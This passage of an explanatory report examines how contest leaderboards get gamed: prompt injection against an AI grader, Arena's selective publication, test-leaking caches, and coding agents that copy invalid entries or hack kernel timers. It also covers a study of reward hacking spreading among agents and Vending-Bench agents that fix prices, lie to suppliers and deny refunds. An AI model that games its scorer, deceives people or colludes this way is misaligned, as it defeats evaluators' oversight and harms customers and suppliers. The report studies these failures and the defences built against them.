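Teams may also exploit a leak without knowing it. Sculley and colleagues mention medical images in which somebody had circled a worrying patch of skin. A model trained on such images could learn to detect the circle, which would be reward hacking even if the team didn't intend it.

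Entrants can also attack the program that marks the answers. In a contest that Meta held on AIcrowd, a platform similar to Kaggle, the leading entry on one leaderboard had an accuracy of 1.00. An entrant called tereka asked on the contest's forum whether the test data had leaked (*Is there any leaked in public leaderboard?*). An organiser replied that the high scores came from prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that a language model will read. The organiser did not say which model the entrants had manipulated, but it was presumably one that graded the answers.

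Prompt injection requires no information about the correct answers, so a hidden test set does not prevent it. The Ladder would not help either, because it would treat a jump to 100% as a clear improvement. The organisers were discussing clearer rules and technical fixes with Meta. They also planned to check all the code before announcing the winners and to disqualify entries that exploited loopholes.

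### How common is overfitting?

These failures don't show how often leaderboards mislead. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. It compared each entry's scores on the public and private parts of the test data. If teams had been overfitting to the public part, public scores would have kept rising while private scores levelled off.

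Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at 34 contests scored by simple accuracy. In all but one, public and private scores rose together. The average gap between them in a contest was usually less than 2 percentage points, and the private score was about as likely to be higher as the public one. They found no large effect even in a contest with more than 35,000 submissions.

Five of the 34 contests had larger gaps, which Roelofs and colleagues traced to the data. In one, the organisers had not split the data into comparable parts. In another, all the test data came from seven people. The other three had a public or private part of 90 to 209 cases. When an entry's accuracy is about 50%, its score typically varies by chance by about 5 points on 90 cases, compared with half a point on 10,000. Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum.

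They then looked at the top 10% of entries, where overfitting would matter most. Public scores for these entries were about 1 point too high in a contest to predict insurance purchases, and too low by a similar amount in a speech-recognition contest.

Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split of an entry's mistakes would produce a gap as large as the real one. Large gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top entries. That may reflect some overfitting, but many entrants probably used the same software libraries, so their entries would have made similar mistakes. Also, even a trivial gap is statistically significant when the test set is very large.

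The other 86 contests used different scoring measures. Their data did not allow the same statistical tests, but the overall pattern looked similar. Sculley and colleagues point to a similar result for ImageNet. When other researchers tested its models on new pictures, the models ranked in much the same order as before.

Blum and Hardt had already suggested a possible explanation. Entrants who use the leaderboard only to check whether a new entry clearly beats their last one behave much as if the Ladder were in place. Kaggle's entrants also know that the prize depends on the private part, so they have good reason not to overfit to the public part.

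The study compared scores, not rankings, so it doesn't contradict Lemus and Marshall's finding that the public top three sometimes missed the eventual winner. Many entries may score within a fraction of a point of one another, so small changes in score can reorder them. The comparison can't detect leaks that affect both parts of the data, and it predates the AI agents that now submit entries. Still, it is good evidence that ordinary repeated use of a large test set does much less damage than a deliberate attack could.

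### Chatbot Arena: votes instead of a test set

Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and is now called Arena, compares AI models without a fixed set of questions. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain that Arena turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating players from the results of their matches:

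P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

Here π is a positive number representing each model's strength. Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale like that of chess ratings. On that scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes and a 100-point lead about 64%. The method accounts for opponents' strength, and it can rank two models that have never been compared directly if both have been compared with some of the same models.

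Arena's score rewards whatever its visitors prefer, which may depend on presentation as much as accuracy. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, tried to separate the two by including an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists in the calculation. The adjusted score estimates a model's strength after allowing for these features.

### Two versions of Llama 4

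When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, Arena's leaderboard listed it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* reported this ranking, then added a correction that the score of 1417 belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta had released.

Willison also quoted Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles (paired comparisons). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) found that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The version that Meta had released ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

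Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledged, despite its title, that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry as experimental. But Meta had not told readers that the result didn't apply to the model they could download. Tuning a model for Arena's voters is designing to the rules, like building a car for a course that nearly always turns left. The ranking became misleading when readers took it as a measure of the downloadable model.

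The drop from 2nd to 32nd is unusually direct evidence of how much tuning can affect a ranking, because both versions came from the same company and visitors to the same site judged them. It does not show how much the formatting and emoticons contributed, since the experimental version may also have given more helpful answers in conversation.

### Private tests and the best of 27

Meta had tested many more versions in private. Singh and colleagues sampled 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and found 27 unreleased models that appeared to be Meta's, plus 10 from Google. They found 16 more from Meta on Arena's leaderboard for models that work with images. They found no unreleased models from academic laboratories. Because the models appeared under code names, the researchers identified their makers by asking the models themselves, which is not fully reliable.

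Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena, so they had a commercial interest in how Arena treats its entrants.

Arena told companies how their private variants had scored, but published scores only for models the companies released. A company could therefore test many variants and release whichever scored highest. Singh and colleagues thought this practice began before the period they sampled. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a different Google model led the next day. Singh and colleagues thought it unlikely that Google could have retaken the lead so quickly without testing several variants at once.

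Picking the highest score tends to overstate how good the winner is, because some scores are too high by luck, even if nobody does anything else to influence the votes. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants, and each has enough votes to give its score a standard error of 10 points. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the winning variant looks about 20 points better than it is.

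| Equally good variants tested | Average overstatement, standard error 10 | Average overstatement, standard error 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

The first few variants increase the overstatement the most, and going from 27 to 50 adds only 2.5 points. Halving the standard error also halves the overstatement, but it takes about four times as many votes.

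A standard error of 10 is realistic for a model with few votes. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of about ±20 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard error is a little over 10. A 17-point difference is therefore unsurprising, but four other models ranked between the two copies. A company that could publish only the higher score would have gained four places by luck.

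Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If the variants' true scores also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest scorer among 27 will be about 28 points above the average. Half of that lead is luck, so its published score will be about 14 points too high. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them.

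In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although the paper's summary gives about 100 points from only 10 variants. Luck alone would add 50 points with 20 variants only if the standard error were about 27. If the standard error were 10, most of a 50-point gain would have to come from real differences between the variants.

### Training on Arena's questions

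Companies that test more models also see more of the questions Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models had together received 29.7%. Some questions are repeated, and 7.3% of those in Cohere's data for December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

To see how much these data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small language model on different mixtures of examples. They tested the copies on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena. For ArenaHard, an AI judge compared the copies' answers with those of an older Meta model.

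| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copies trained on Arena's data did much better on Arena's questions but slightly worse on MMLU. This is overfitting to a leaderboard, because the gain did not carry over to the other test. The experiment does not show how many points such training would add on the real leaderboard, where people vote, or whether any company trained its models this way.

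### Arena's reply

Arena first replied that it published a score only for the model a company released, so the company could not just report its highest score. Willison was disappointed because the reply did not address selective publication. A company can see its models' private scores before choosing which one to release, so the released model's score can still be too high.

In a longer response, Arena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many variants as Arena had capacity for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. That policy may still favour large companies, which have more variants to test. Arena also pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error.

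Arena itself estimated the selection effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which agrees with the table above if the standard error is about 5. The technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* objected that Singh and colleagues' simulated gain depended entirely on the spread of scores they had assumed.

The two sides were partly measuring different things. Arena simulated identical models, so its 11-point gain comes entirely from luck. A 50-point gain would probably also include the benefit of choosing among models that differ. Arena considers that benefit good because it helps companies find their best model, but the model Arena's visitors like best may not be the best for other uses.

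Arena also said that the bias fades as new votes arrive. If the score pools all the votes, a 20-point overstatement falls to 10 points once a model has as many new votes as test votes, and to 2 points once it has nine times as many. Counting only votes cast after the company had chosen which model to release would remove this bias immediately.

### Policy changes up to late 2026

In mid-2025, Arena added a public list of retired models and promised to share all the votes behind its public leaderboard, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. The policy also explicitly allowed companies to test several variants before a release.

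In its response to Singh and colleagues, Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes, but only if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* applied a similar "preliminary" label to every model that had first appeared anonymously, but no longer gave the number of new votes required.

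The April policy also addressed the kind of confusion Llama 4 had caused. A company that wants a model on the leaderboard before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

The table compares Singh and colleagues' main recommendations with Arena's policy as of late October 2026, as given in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

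| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives private results to the company and publishes scores only for models that qualify as public |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Companies may test several, with no fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances of selection, with some adjustments |
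| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena became more open about its public leaderboard but still allows selective publication. A company can withdraw an unreleased model during testing, but nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. The preliminary label indicates that a score may be too high, but not how many other variants the company tried.

When Arena updated its ranking method, it also began to show, beside each model's rank, the best and worst rank the model could have given the margins of error. These ranges would have given readers a reason not to give much weight to the four places between Cohere's identical copies.

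By then Arena had become a business with AI developers among its customers. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Arena launched a paid service in September 2025 that offers detailed analysis based on visitors' feedback, and that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the service was bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026. Customers can use this feedback to make their models more useful or just to please Arena's voters. The income also gives Arena a reason to avoid rules that large developers would dislike, although neither report suggests that paying improves a model's rank.

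Besides visitors' preferences, Arena has started to measure failures that a visitor comparing two polished answers could easily miss. Its *Product Changelog* says that in October 2026 Arena introduced an index of how often AI agents take unauthorised actions, attribute information to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task.

In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEvals, which ranks models with programs based on millions of past votes instead of asking new voters. This is presumably faster, but it could bring back the problem that Blum and Hardt studied. A company that can submit repeatedly to the same program can learn which answers score well. A margin like the Ladder's would reduce how much the company learns from each submission. It would not help if a style of answer earned undeserved high scores on every question, as the injected prompts on AIcrowd apparently did.

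## Programming contests entered with AI agents

A coding agent (an AI agent that writes and runs programs) can try far more entries against an automatic scorer than a person can. In 2026, many entrants used such agents in two sets of contests, one run by OpenAI (Parameter Golf) and the other by GPU MODE, a community of programmers who write software for graphics processors (GPUs). Both organizers published their scoring code, and some of the most impressive scores in each set turned out to be invalid.

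### A language model in 16 megabytes

The official terms of OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest (OpenAI, 2026) set its dates as 18 March to 30 April. Entrants had to build the best language model they could, fitting the model and its training code into 16 megabytes and training it in at most ten minutes on eight powerful GPUs. More than 1,000 people took part and submitted over 2,000 entries, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*. OpenAI also used the contest to look for talented researchers.

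The score was the number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of a fixed collection of web text. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ p over all tokens) / (number of bytes)

A token that the model gave a 50% probability takes 1 bit to encode, and one at 90% takes 0.15 bits. Lower scores are better. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244 and the best verified entry by the deadline scored 1.058.

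One early gain came from changing how the program read the test text, without changing the model. The starting program cut the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so it predicted the first tokens of each block with almost no context. Entrants used overlapping blocks, which gave the model 960 earlier tokens as context for each scored token and improved the score by 0.032. They designed this method to fit the contest's rules, and verified entries used it openly.

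### Caches that looked up the answer

The 16-megabyte limit applied to the submitted files but not to the memory a program used during the test. Entrants could therefore build a cache, a table that counted which tokens had followed each short sequence so far, and mix those counts into the model's predictions. Web pages repeat many phrases, so a cache can legitimately improve predictions, as long as the program scores each token before adding it to the table.

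However, many of the caches had a flaw. They used a hash table, which converts each combination of context and next token into a slot number. When a program scored a token, it looked up only the slot for the context plus the correct next token, so it was using the correct token to decide how much probability to give that token.

Suppose the table is so full that unrelated combinations share slots, and every lookup gives a probability of 90%. The program assigns 90% to the correct token, and its loss is only 0.15 bits, which is an almost perfect score. But it would have assigned 90% to any of the 1,024 possible tokens if that one had been correct, and real probabilities must add up to 1. When they are scaled down to do so, each token gets 1/1,024 and the loss is 10 bits, because the cache holds no information about the text.

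In the entry *0.8128 BPB* (shinegami-2002, 2026), the model alone scored 1.1218, and such a cache lowered the score to 0.8128. This was almost twice the improvement that verified entries made over the whole contest. Another participant reviewed the code and noticed that the cache had found a match for 99.994% of tokens, far more than repeated phrases could explain.

On 27 March, an OpenAI organiser ruled that caches of this kind were not allowed, because including the correct token in the lookup leaked the test text. The same day, an entry listed on OpenAI's *Pull requests* (2026) claimed a score of 0.00000035. At that rate, a megabyte of text would compress to about a third of a bit, far less than any language model could legitimately achieve.

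Some entrants thought the ruling was unfair. In *Return to the Competition*, Maio called it a retroactive ban on caching and wrote that it had invalidated his entry, which scored 0.9642. He also quoted the rules as saying that evaluation methods were unrestricted. But the ruling did not ban all caches. The participant who had reviewed shinegami-2002's entry later judged Maio's cache code to be clean and questioned only whether its running time of about 15 minutes was allowed.

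Maio then tried another method, which froze the model and tuned a small correction for each stretch of text during the test. It lowered his score to 0.7406. But the program tuned the correction on the same tokens it then scored. This broke the principle, stated in a guide to valid entries, that a prediction may depend only on the submitted files and the preceding text.

Maio estimated that the correction lost 95% of its benefit when he tuned it only on earlier text. The loss may have been greater, because he reports scores of 1.1775 with this permitted version and 1.1602 without any correction, which would mean the correction made the score slightly worse.

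Flawed entries can also mislead people who study the contest afterwards. Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared 84 techniques and found that one kind of cache helped most clearly among already competitive entries, with an average gain of 0.080. They had removed 48 entries that scored below 0.9 as suspected leaks, but a flawed entry that scored 0.95 would have stayed in, and entrants reported most of the scores themselves. The estimated gain may be too high, because the verified record improved by only about 0.006 in the final phase, when they say these caches became important.

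### Agents that copied invalid entries

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of entrants mentioned using coding agents, and that many entries were small changes to existing top-scoring entries. This often helped because it spread good ideas quickly. But when an entry that broke the rules scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied it and continued with the same invalid approach.

The entries contain some evidence of this. Shinegami-2002 credited the cache to an earlier entry, and the reviewer found the same flawed pattern in 10 of the 20 entries examined. The reviewer had chosen those 20 as priorities, so they do not show how common the flaw was overall.

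Slow verification probably made the problem worse. OpenAI reproduced every result on its official leaderboard, but Maio complained in early April that the leaderboard was far behind the contest. Anyone looking for ideas to build on had to use the public list of entries, whose scores nobody had checked.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents learn to cheat from one another. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents running on six leading AI models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

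In most of the experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Vaid then changed one thing at a time.

| Comparison | Cheated in the first case | Cheated in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| No accepted cheat in the record, or one (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 44% | 96% |
| The same (GPT-4.1) | 9% | 86% |
| The same (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 17% | 58% |
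| Cheat accepted, or accepted and then reversed by an audit | 96% | 68% |
| Unlabelled cheat without a warning, or with a teammate's warning | 64% | 21% |
| New problem after seeing an empty record, or an accepted cheat | 32% | 70% |

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In live teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced most of this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Once agents could see that a live teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated.

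Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents cheated if the record showed an accepted cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. The cheating did not always last, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

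The results depend heavily on the model. Fourteen of the experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna. When Claude Opus 5.5 was given an accepted cheat to copy, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that in another study, by Hu and colleagues, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so which model cheats more may depend on the setting.

Vaid's experiments make OpenAI's account of copying more believable. They show that a working cheat in a shared record can cause agents to cheat when they otherwise would not, and that marking the cheat as rejected may not be enough to prevent this. If the same holds in Parameter Golf, agents could keep copying an entry after it was ruled invalid, as long as they could still read its code.

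These results do not show that competition caused the copying. Vaid's agents were teammates with no prize to win. They had no honest way to pass the faulty test, while Parameter Golf's entrants had many honest ways to improve. Vaid's agents also had an explicit rule against the cheat, whereas some entrants copied the caches before OpenAI had ruled on them. An organiser could measure the effect of seeing unverified entries in a contest by hiding them from a randomly chosen half of the entrants and comparing how many invalid ideas each half submitted.

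### Who did the gaming?

It is unclear from the report of agents copying invalid entries how much their owners knew. An agent may copy a flawed cache while its owner believes the entry is valid. An owner may ask only for the lowest score and not look closely at how the agent gets it. Or the owner may choose the exploit and have the agent write the code. The first case is reward hacking if the agent exploits the flaw on its own, and the last is specification gaming by a person using the agent as a tool.

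Shinegami-2002's entry lists Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author of the code, but that doesn't show who decided to use the cache. The entry cites its source and includes the log that exposed the flaw, so this looks more like an honest mistake than concealment.

Maio's account is clearer about what the human did. He chose the method himself, publicly questioned when it became memorising the test, and held back a version that scored 0.6633 because he thought it was too aggressive. He also asked seven AI models to review his code. They agreed on three bugs, but fixing them made the score worse, and he concluded that the only truth was "the number that comes back from the eval script".

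It makes sense to hold the entrant responsible for the purposes of ranking, since the entrant chose to submit the work and would get the credit. A researcher who wants to know how an AI model behaves also needs at least the owner's instructions and a log of the agent's actions. Organisers can also separate the two kinds of entry from the start. SyFI (2026), a team from the University of Washington, describes a programming contest at the MLSys 2026 conference that ran each track in two modes, including one in which the agent did the whole job.

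### Timing GPU kernels

Entrants in GPU MODE's contests submitted kernels, small programs that carry out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. The platform checks that a kernel gives correct results and then times it. The score is the running time in seconds, according to KernelBot, the platform's data page. Zhang (2025), in *My Blackwell NVFP4 Kernel Hackathon Journey*, reports a final time of 22.392 microseconds for one problem. That contest, NVIDIA's *Blackwell NVFP4 Kernel Hackathon*, offered hardware to three winners per problem and a powerful computer to the fastest entrant overall.

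Publishing the scoring program lets entrants test their kernels properly and see how the organisers will judge them. It also lets an agent see exactly when the timer starts and stops, and which results the program checks. The submitted code may run on the same machine as the timer, so it may be able to interfere with the timing.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from KernelBench, a set of kernel problems for AI models. On two occasions, agents that could read the scoring code found a way to distort the speed comparison. Agents without the code never found it in 49 attempts.

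*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a few broad categories of exploit, in which agents hid work from the timer, reused stored results instead of computing them again, or tampered with the scoring environment. The NVIDIA researchers had set agents to speed up 235 kernels and flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions for reward hacking. These agents were not competing for a prize in a public contest, so an automatic score for speed was apparently enough to produce the behaviour. We therefore can't assume that rivalry between people explains it in GPU MODE's contests.

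### KernelGuard

GPU MODE responded with a screening system called KernelGuard. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe its three layers of checks in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*. The first is a set of fixed rules, written with the help of experts, for detecting suspicious code. The second flags kernels that run faster than the hardware allows. The third is an AI model that inspects the code for new tricks. Its high-confidence findings become additional fixed rules, which take less compute to apply and are easier for people to check.

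Baslak and colleagues studied three AMD kernel contests over 32 days. Before KernelGuard was introduced, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacked. Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) were hacked. At the earlier rate, about 1,414 of the later submissions would have been hacked.

The fall is large, but the before-and-after comparison includes only detected hacks. Once KernelGuard blocks familiar tricks, entrants have a reason to look for ones it misses. If entrants had kept hacking at the old rate and about 1,260 hacks had gone undetected in the second period, the reported figure would still be 0.37%.

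Some entrants may also have run out of ideas or left, and one agent submitting the same trick repeatedly could account for many of the early hacks. Counting the entrants who submitted hacks, as well as the hacks themselves, would help separate these explanations.

Experts could estimate the number of missed hacks by reading a random sample of the submissions that passed. If they checked 800 and found no hacks, the true rate among all passing submissions would probably be below 0.4%. They would also need to check every leading entry, because one undetected hack can put an entry in first place.

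Entrants can test their code against the rule-based part of the screening system before they submit it. *KernelGuard* (SinatrasC) offers this part as a free download, with a default setting and a stricter one that catches more. This helps honest entrants avoid false alarms, but it also gives an agent a second scoring program to practise against.

### Speeds that are physically impossible

A physical speed limit is harder to argue with than a rule about suspicious code. A GPU can do only so many calculations per second and move only so much data, so for any kernel

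minimum time = the larger of (calculations / peak calculation rate) and (bytes moved / peak data rate)

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* applies this to multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns on NVIDIA's H100. The job takes about 137 billion calculations and moves about 96 megabytes. Each second, the H100 can do roughly 989 trillion calculations of this type and move about 3.35 trillion bytes. The calculations therefore take at least 0.14 milliseconds and moving the data takes about 0.03, so a reported time of 0.05 milliseconds must be wrong.

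This check catches only the most extreme results. If the best honest kernel takes 0.20 milliseconds, a dishonest one that reports 0.15 will pass as long as the estimated limit is lower than that. The check can also flag an honest kernel. Lin and colleagues' method considers the size of the data but not its contents, so a kernel that takes advantage of repeated values could honestly beat the estimate. They therefore treat a result faster than the limit as a reason to investigate, not as proof of cheating.

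Stricter rules can prevent some exploits altogether, but they also restrict honest entrants. Lin and colleagues banned a standard way of running several streams of GPU work at once because agents had used it to hide work from the timer. The ban also rules out some legitimate kernels. *CANN Bench* (2026), a test for kernels on Huawei's Ascend chips, includes such protections in its specification from the start. A submission gets credit for speed only if the scorer detects that the submission's own kernel is doing the work.

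### People, and agents that attack the scorer

Human reviewers can recognise a trick that no rule describes, but they can't read everything. In Parameter Golf, hundreds of entries sometimes arrived in a day, so OpenAI built a screening bot with Codex, its coding agent, to flag suspicious ones for its staff. Lin and colleagues reserve human review for the fastest kernels, which they might adopt as the standard for later entries. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, as long as the automatic checks don't discard good entries before anyone sees them.

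Organisers can also attack their own scorer before the contest opens. Zhong and colleagues automated this with three AI agents. A "hacker" tries to get full marks without solving the task. If it succeeds, a "fixer" changes the scoring program to block the exploit. A "solver" then attempts the task honestly, and if the new program rejects its work, the fixer's change is undone. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails, up to a maximum of ten times.

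The agents' defenses were more effective on KernelBench, where the share of known exploits that worked fell from 62% to 0%, than on Terminal Bench, a varied set of computer tasks, where it fell only from 50% to 39%. KernelBench's problems all share one scoring program, so one repair protects every problem, while each Terminal Bench task has its own tests. GPU MODE's contests are probably more like KernelBench in this respect.

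Even on KernelBench, the fixer blocked a legitimate way of building kernels along with the exploits. Zhong and colleagues missed this because, to save time, they had replaced the solver with a single reference solution that did not use that method. Some automatic repairs in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge similarly broke working software. A contest organiser would need to test each change against a varied collection of honest entries, which past contests can supply. According to *KernelBot*, a paper on GPU MODE's platform, the organisers publish all submissions when a contest ends.

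## Vending-Bench Arena: AI agents competing for profit

The coding agents in Parameter Golf and GPU MODE's contests gained points by exploiting flaws in a scoring program. In Vending-Bench Arena, AI agents run competing vending machines in a simulated San Francisco, so they can also gain at the expense of suppliers, customers and one another. Andon Labs, which tests how AI agents behave over long periods of unsupervised work, created the contest. Its 2026 reports describe price-fixing, invented quotes and ignored refund requests. They also let us roughly check whether the agents that behaved worst earned the most.

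### A year of buying and selling

Andon Labs first tested agents one at a time. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) examined whether language models could keep doing simple business tasks well over a very long run. Some models usually made a profit, but every model collapsed in some runs, for example after forgetting an order or misreading a delivery schedule.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. The agent looks for suppliers on the internet, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. It also pays a site fee of $2 a day, and the run ends early if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, others deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

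An agent's score is its final bank balance. Andon Labs tells each agent that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance" and that unrealised profits don't count. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Manthorpe, February 2026) quotes a blunter instruction, to do "whatever it takes" to maximise the balance.

In the Arena, each agent has its own machine at the same site and can email, trade with and pay its rivals. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, reported that the agents know their rivals are AI models but see only human names. Agents can also complain to a management address. According to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, management always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act on it, but it never acted.

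The Arena scores each agent on its own balance rather than its rank. A cartel that makes every member equally richer therefore raises all of their scores, at the expense of only the simulated customers. In a winner-take-all contest, the same cartel would leave the ranking unchanged.

### A price floor and a one-cent cut

One such cartel formed and broke down in a July 2026 game among Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed.

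A one-cent price difference matters because Arena customers almost always pick the cheapest option. Suppose the three machines sell 90 bottles a day in total. If all charge $2.15, each sells 30 and makes a $19.50 profit. An agent that charges $2.14 while the others hold their price sells all 90 and makes $57.60. If its rivals match the new price the next day, each machine makes $19.20 a day, so the cheating agent gains $38.10 on the first day and loses only 30 cents a day afterwards. If the rivals instead start a price war that eliminates all profit, the cheating agent is worse off once the war has lasted two days.

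Opus 5 only matched the price. According to Сизов, Opus 5's water sales had fallen to zero overnight, and it emailed Sol, accusing it of manipulation but saying it would not report Sol to management because Sol had been competitive, not fraudulent. When Opus 5 also cut its price to $2.14, Sol complained to management and asked for a fine or disqualification.

### The record from February to September

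Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, and Andon Labs then looked for its pattern of behaviour in later models. Claude World, a site about Anthropic's models, reports that Opus 4.6 told a supplier it was a loyal customer ordering only from them, although it had bought from competitors, and got 40% off. In its review of the year, the model listed not paying refunds as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. In the Arena, it organised a cartel with all three of its rivals.

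The table summarises the Arena results that Andon Labs or the press reported after that.

| Month | Games | Result | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | – | GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, GPT-5.5 played clean |
| May | – | Opus 4.8 lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices but did not deceive |
| June | 5 | Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 proposed every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted some, GPT-5.5 none |
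| July | 6 | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
| September | 4 | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 | no cartels, but all three lied to suppliers |

*GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) relies for the April result on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had an obvious interest in it. But Andon Labs later confirmed that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were real.

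In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs (2026) found none of the deception it had seen in Anthropic's other recent models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often. In one case it raised the price of its main drinks by about 34% after an agreement, and it threatened a price war against a rival that had strayed from the agreed prices.

Fable 5, from another line of Anthropic's models, lied to a supplier about a competitor's lower quote and proposed every cartel in its five Arena games. Because five games is a small sample, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added results from other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other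 agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to collude. This only partly explains the gap, because the share of its emails that tried to coordinate was more than double Opus 4.8's.

Opus 5's record in July is harder to attribute to chance. If it colluded in 60% of games on average, it would collude in six out of six games less than 5% of the time. It also broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

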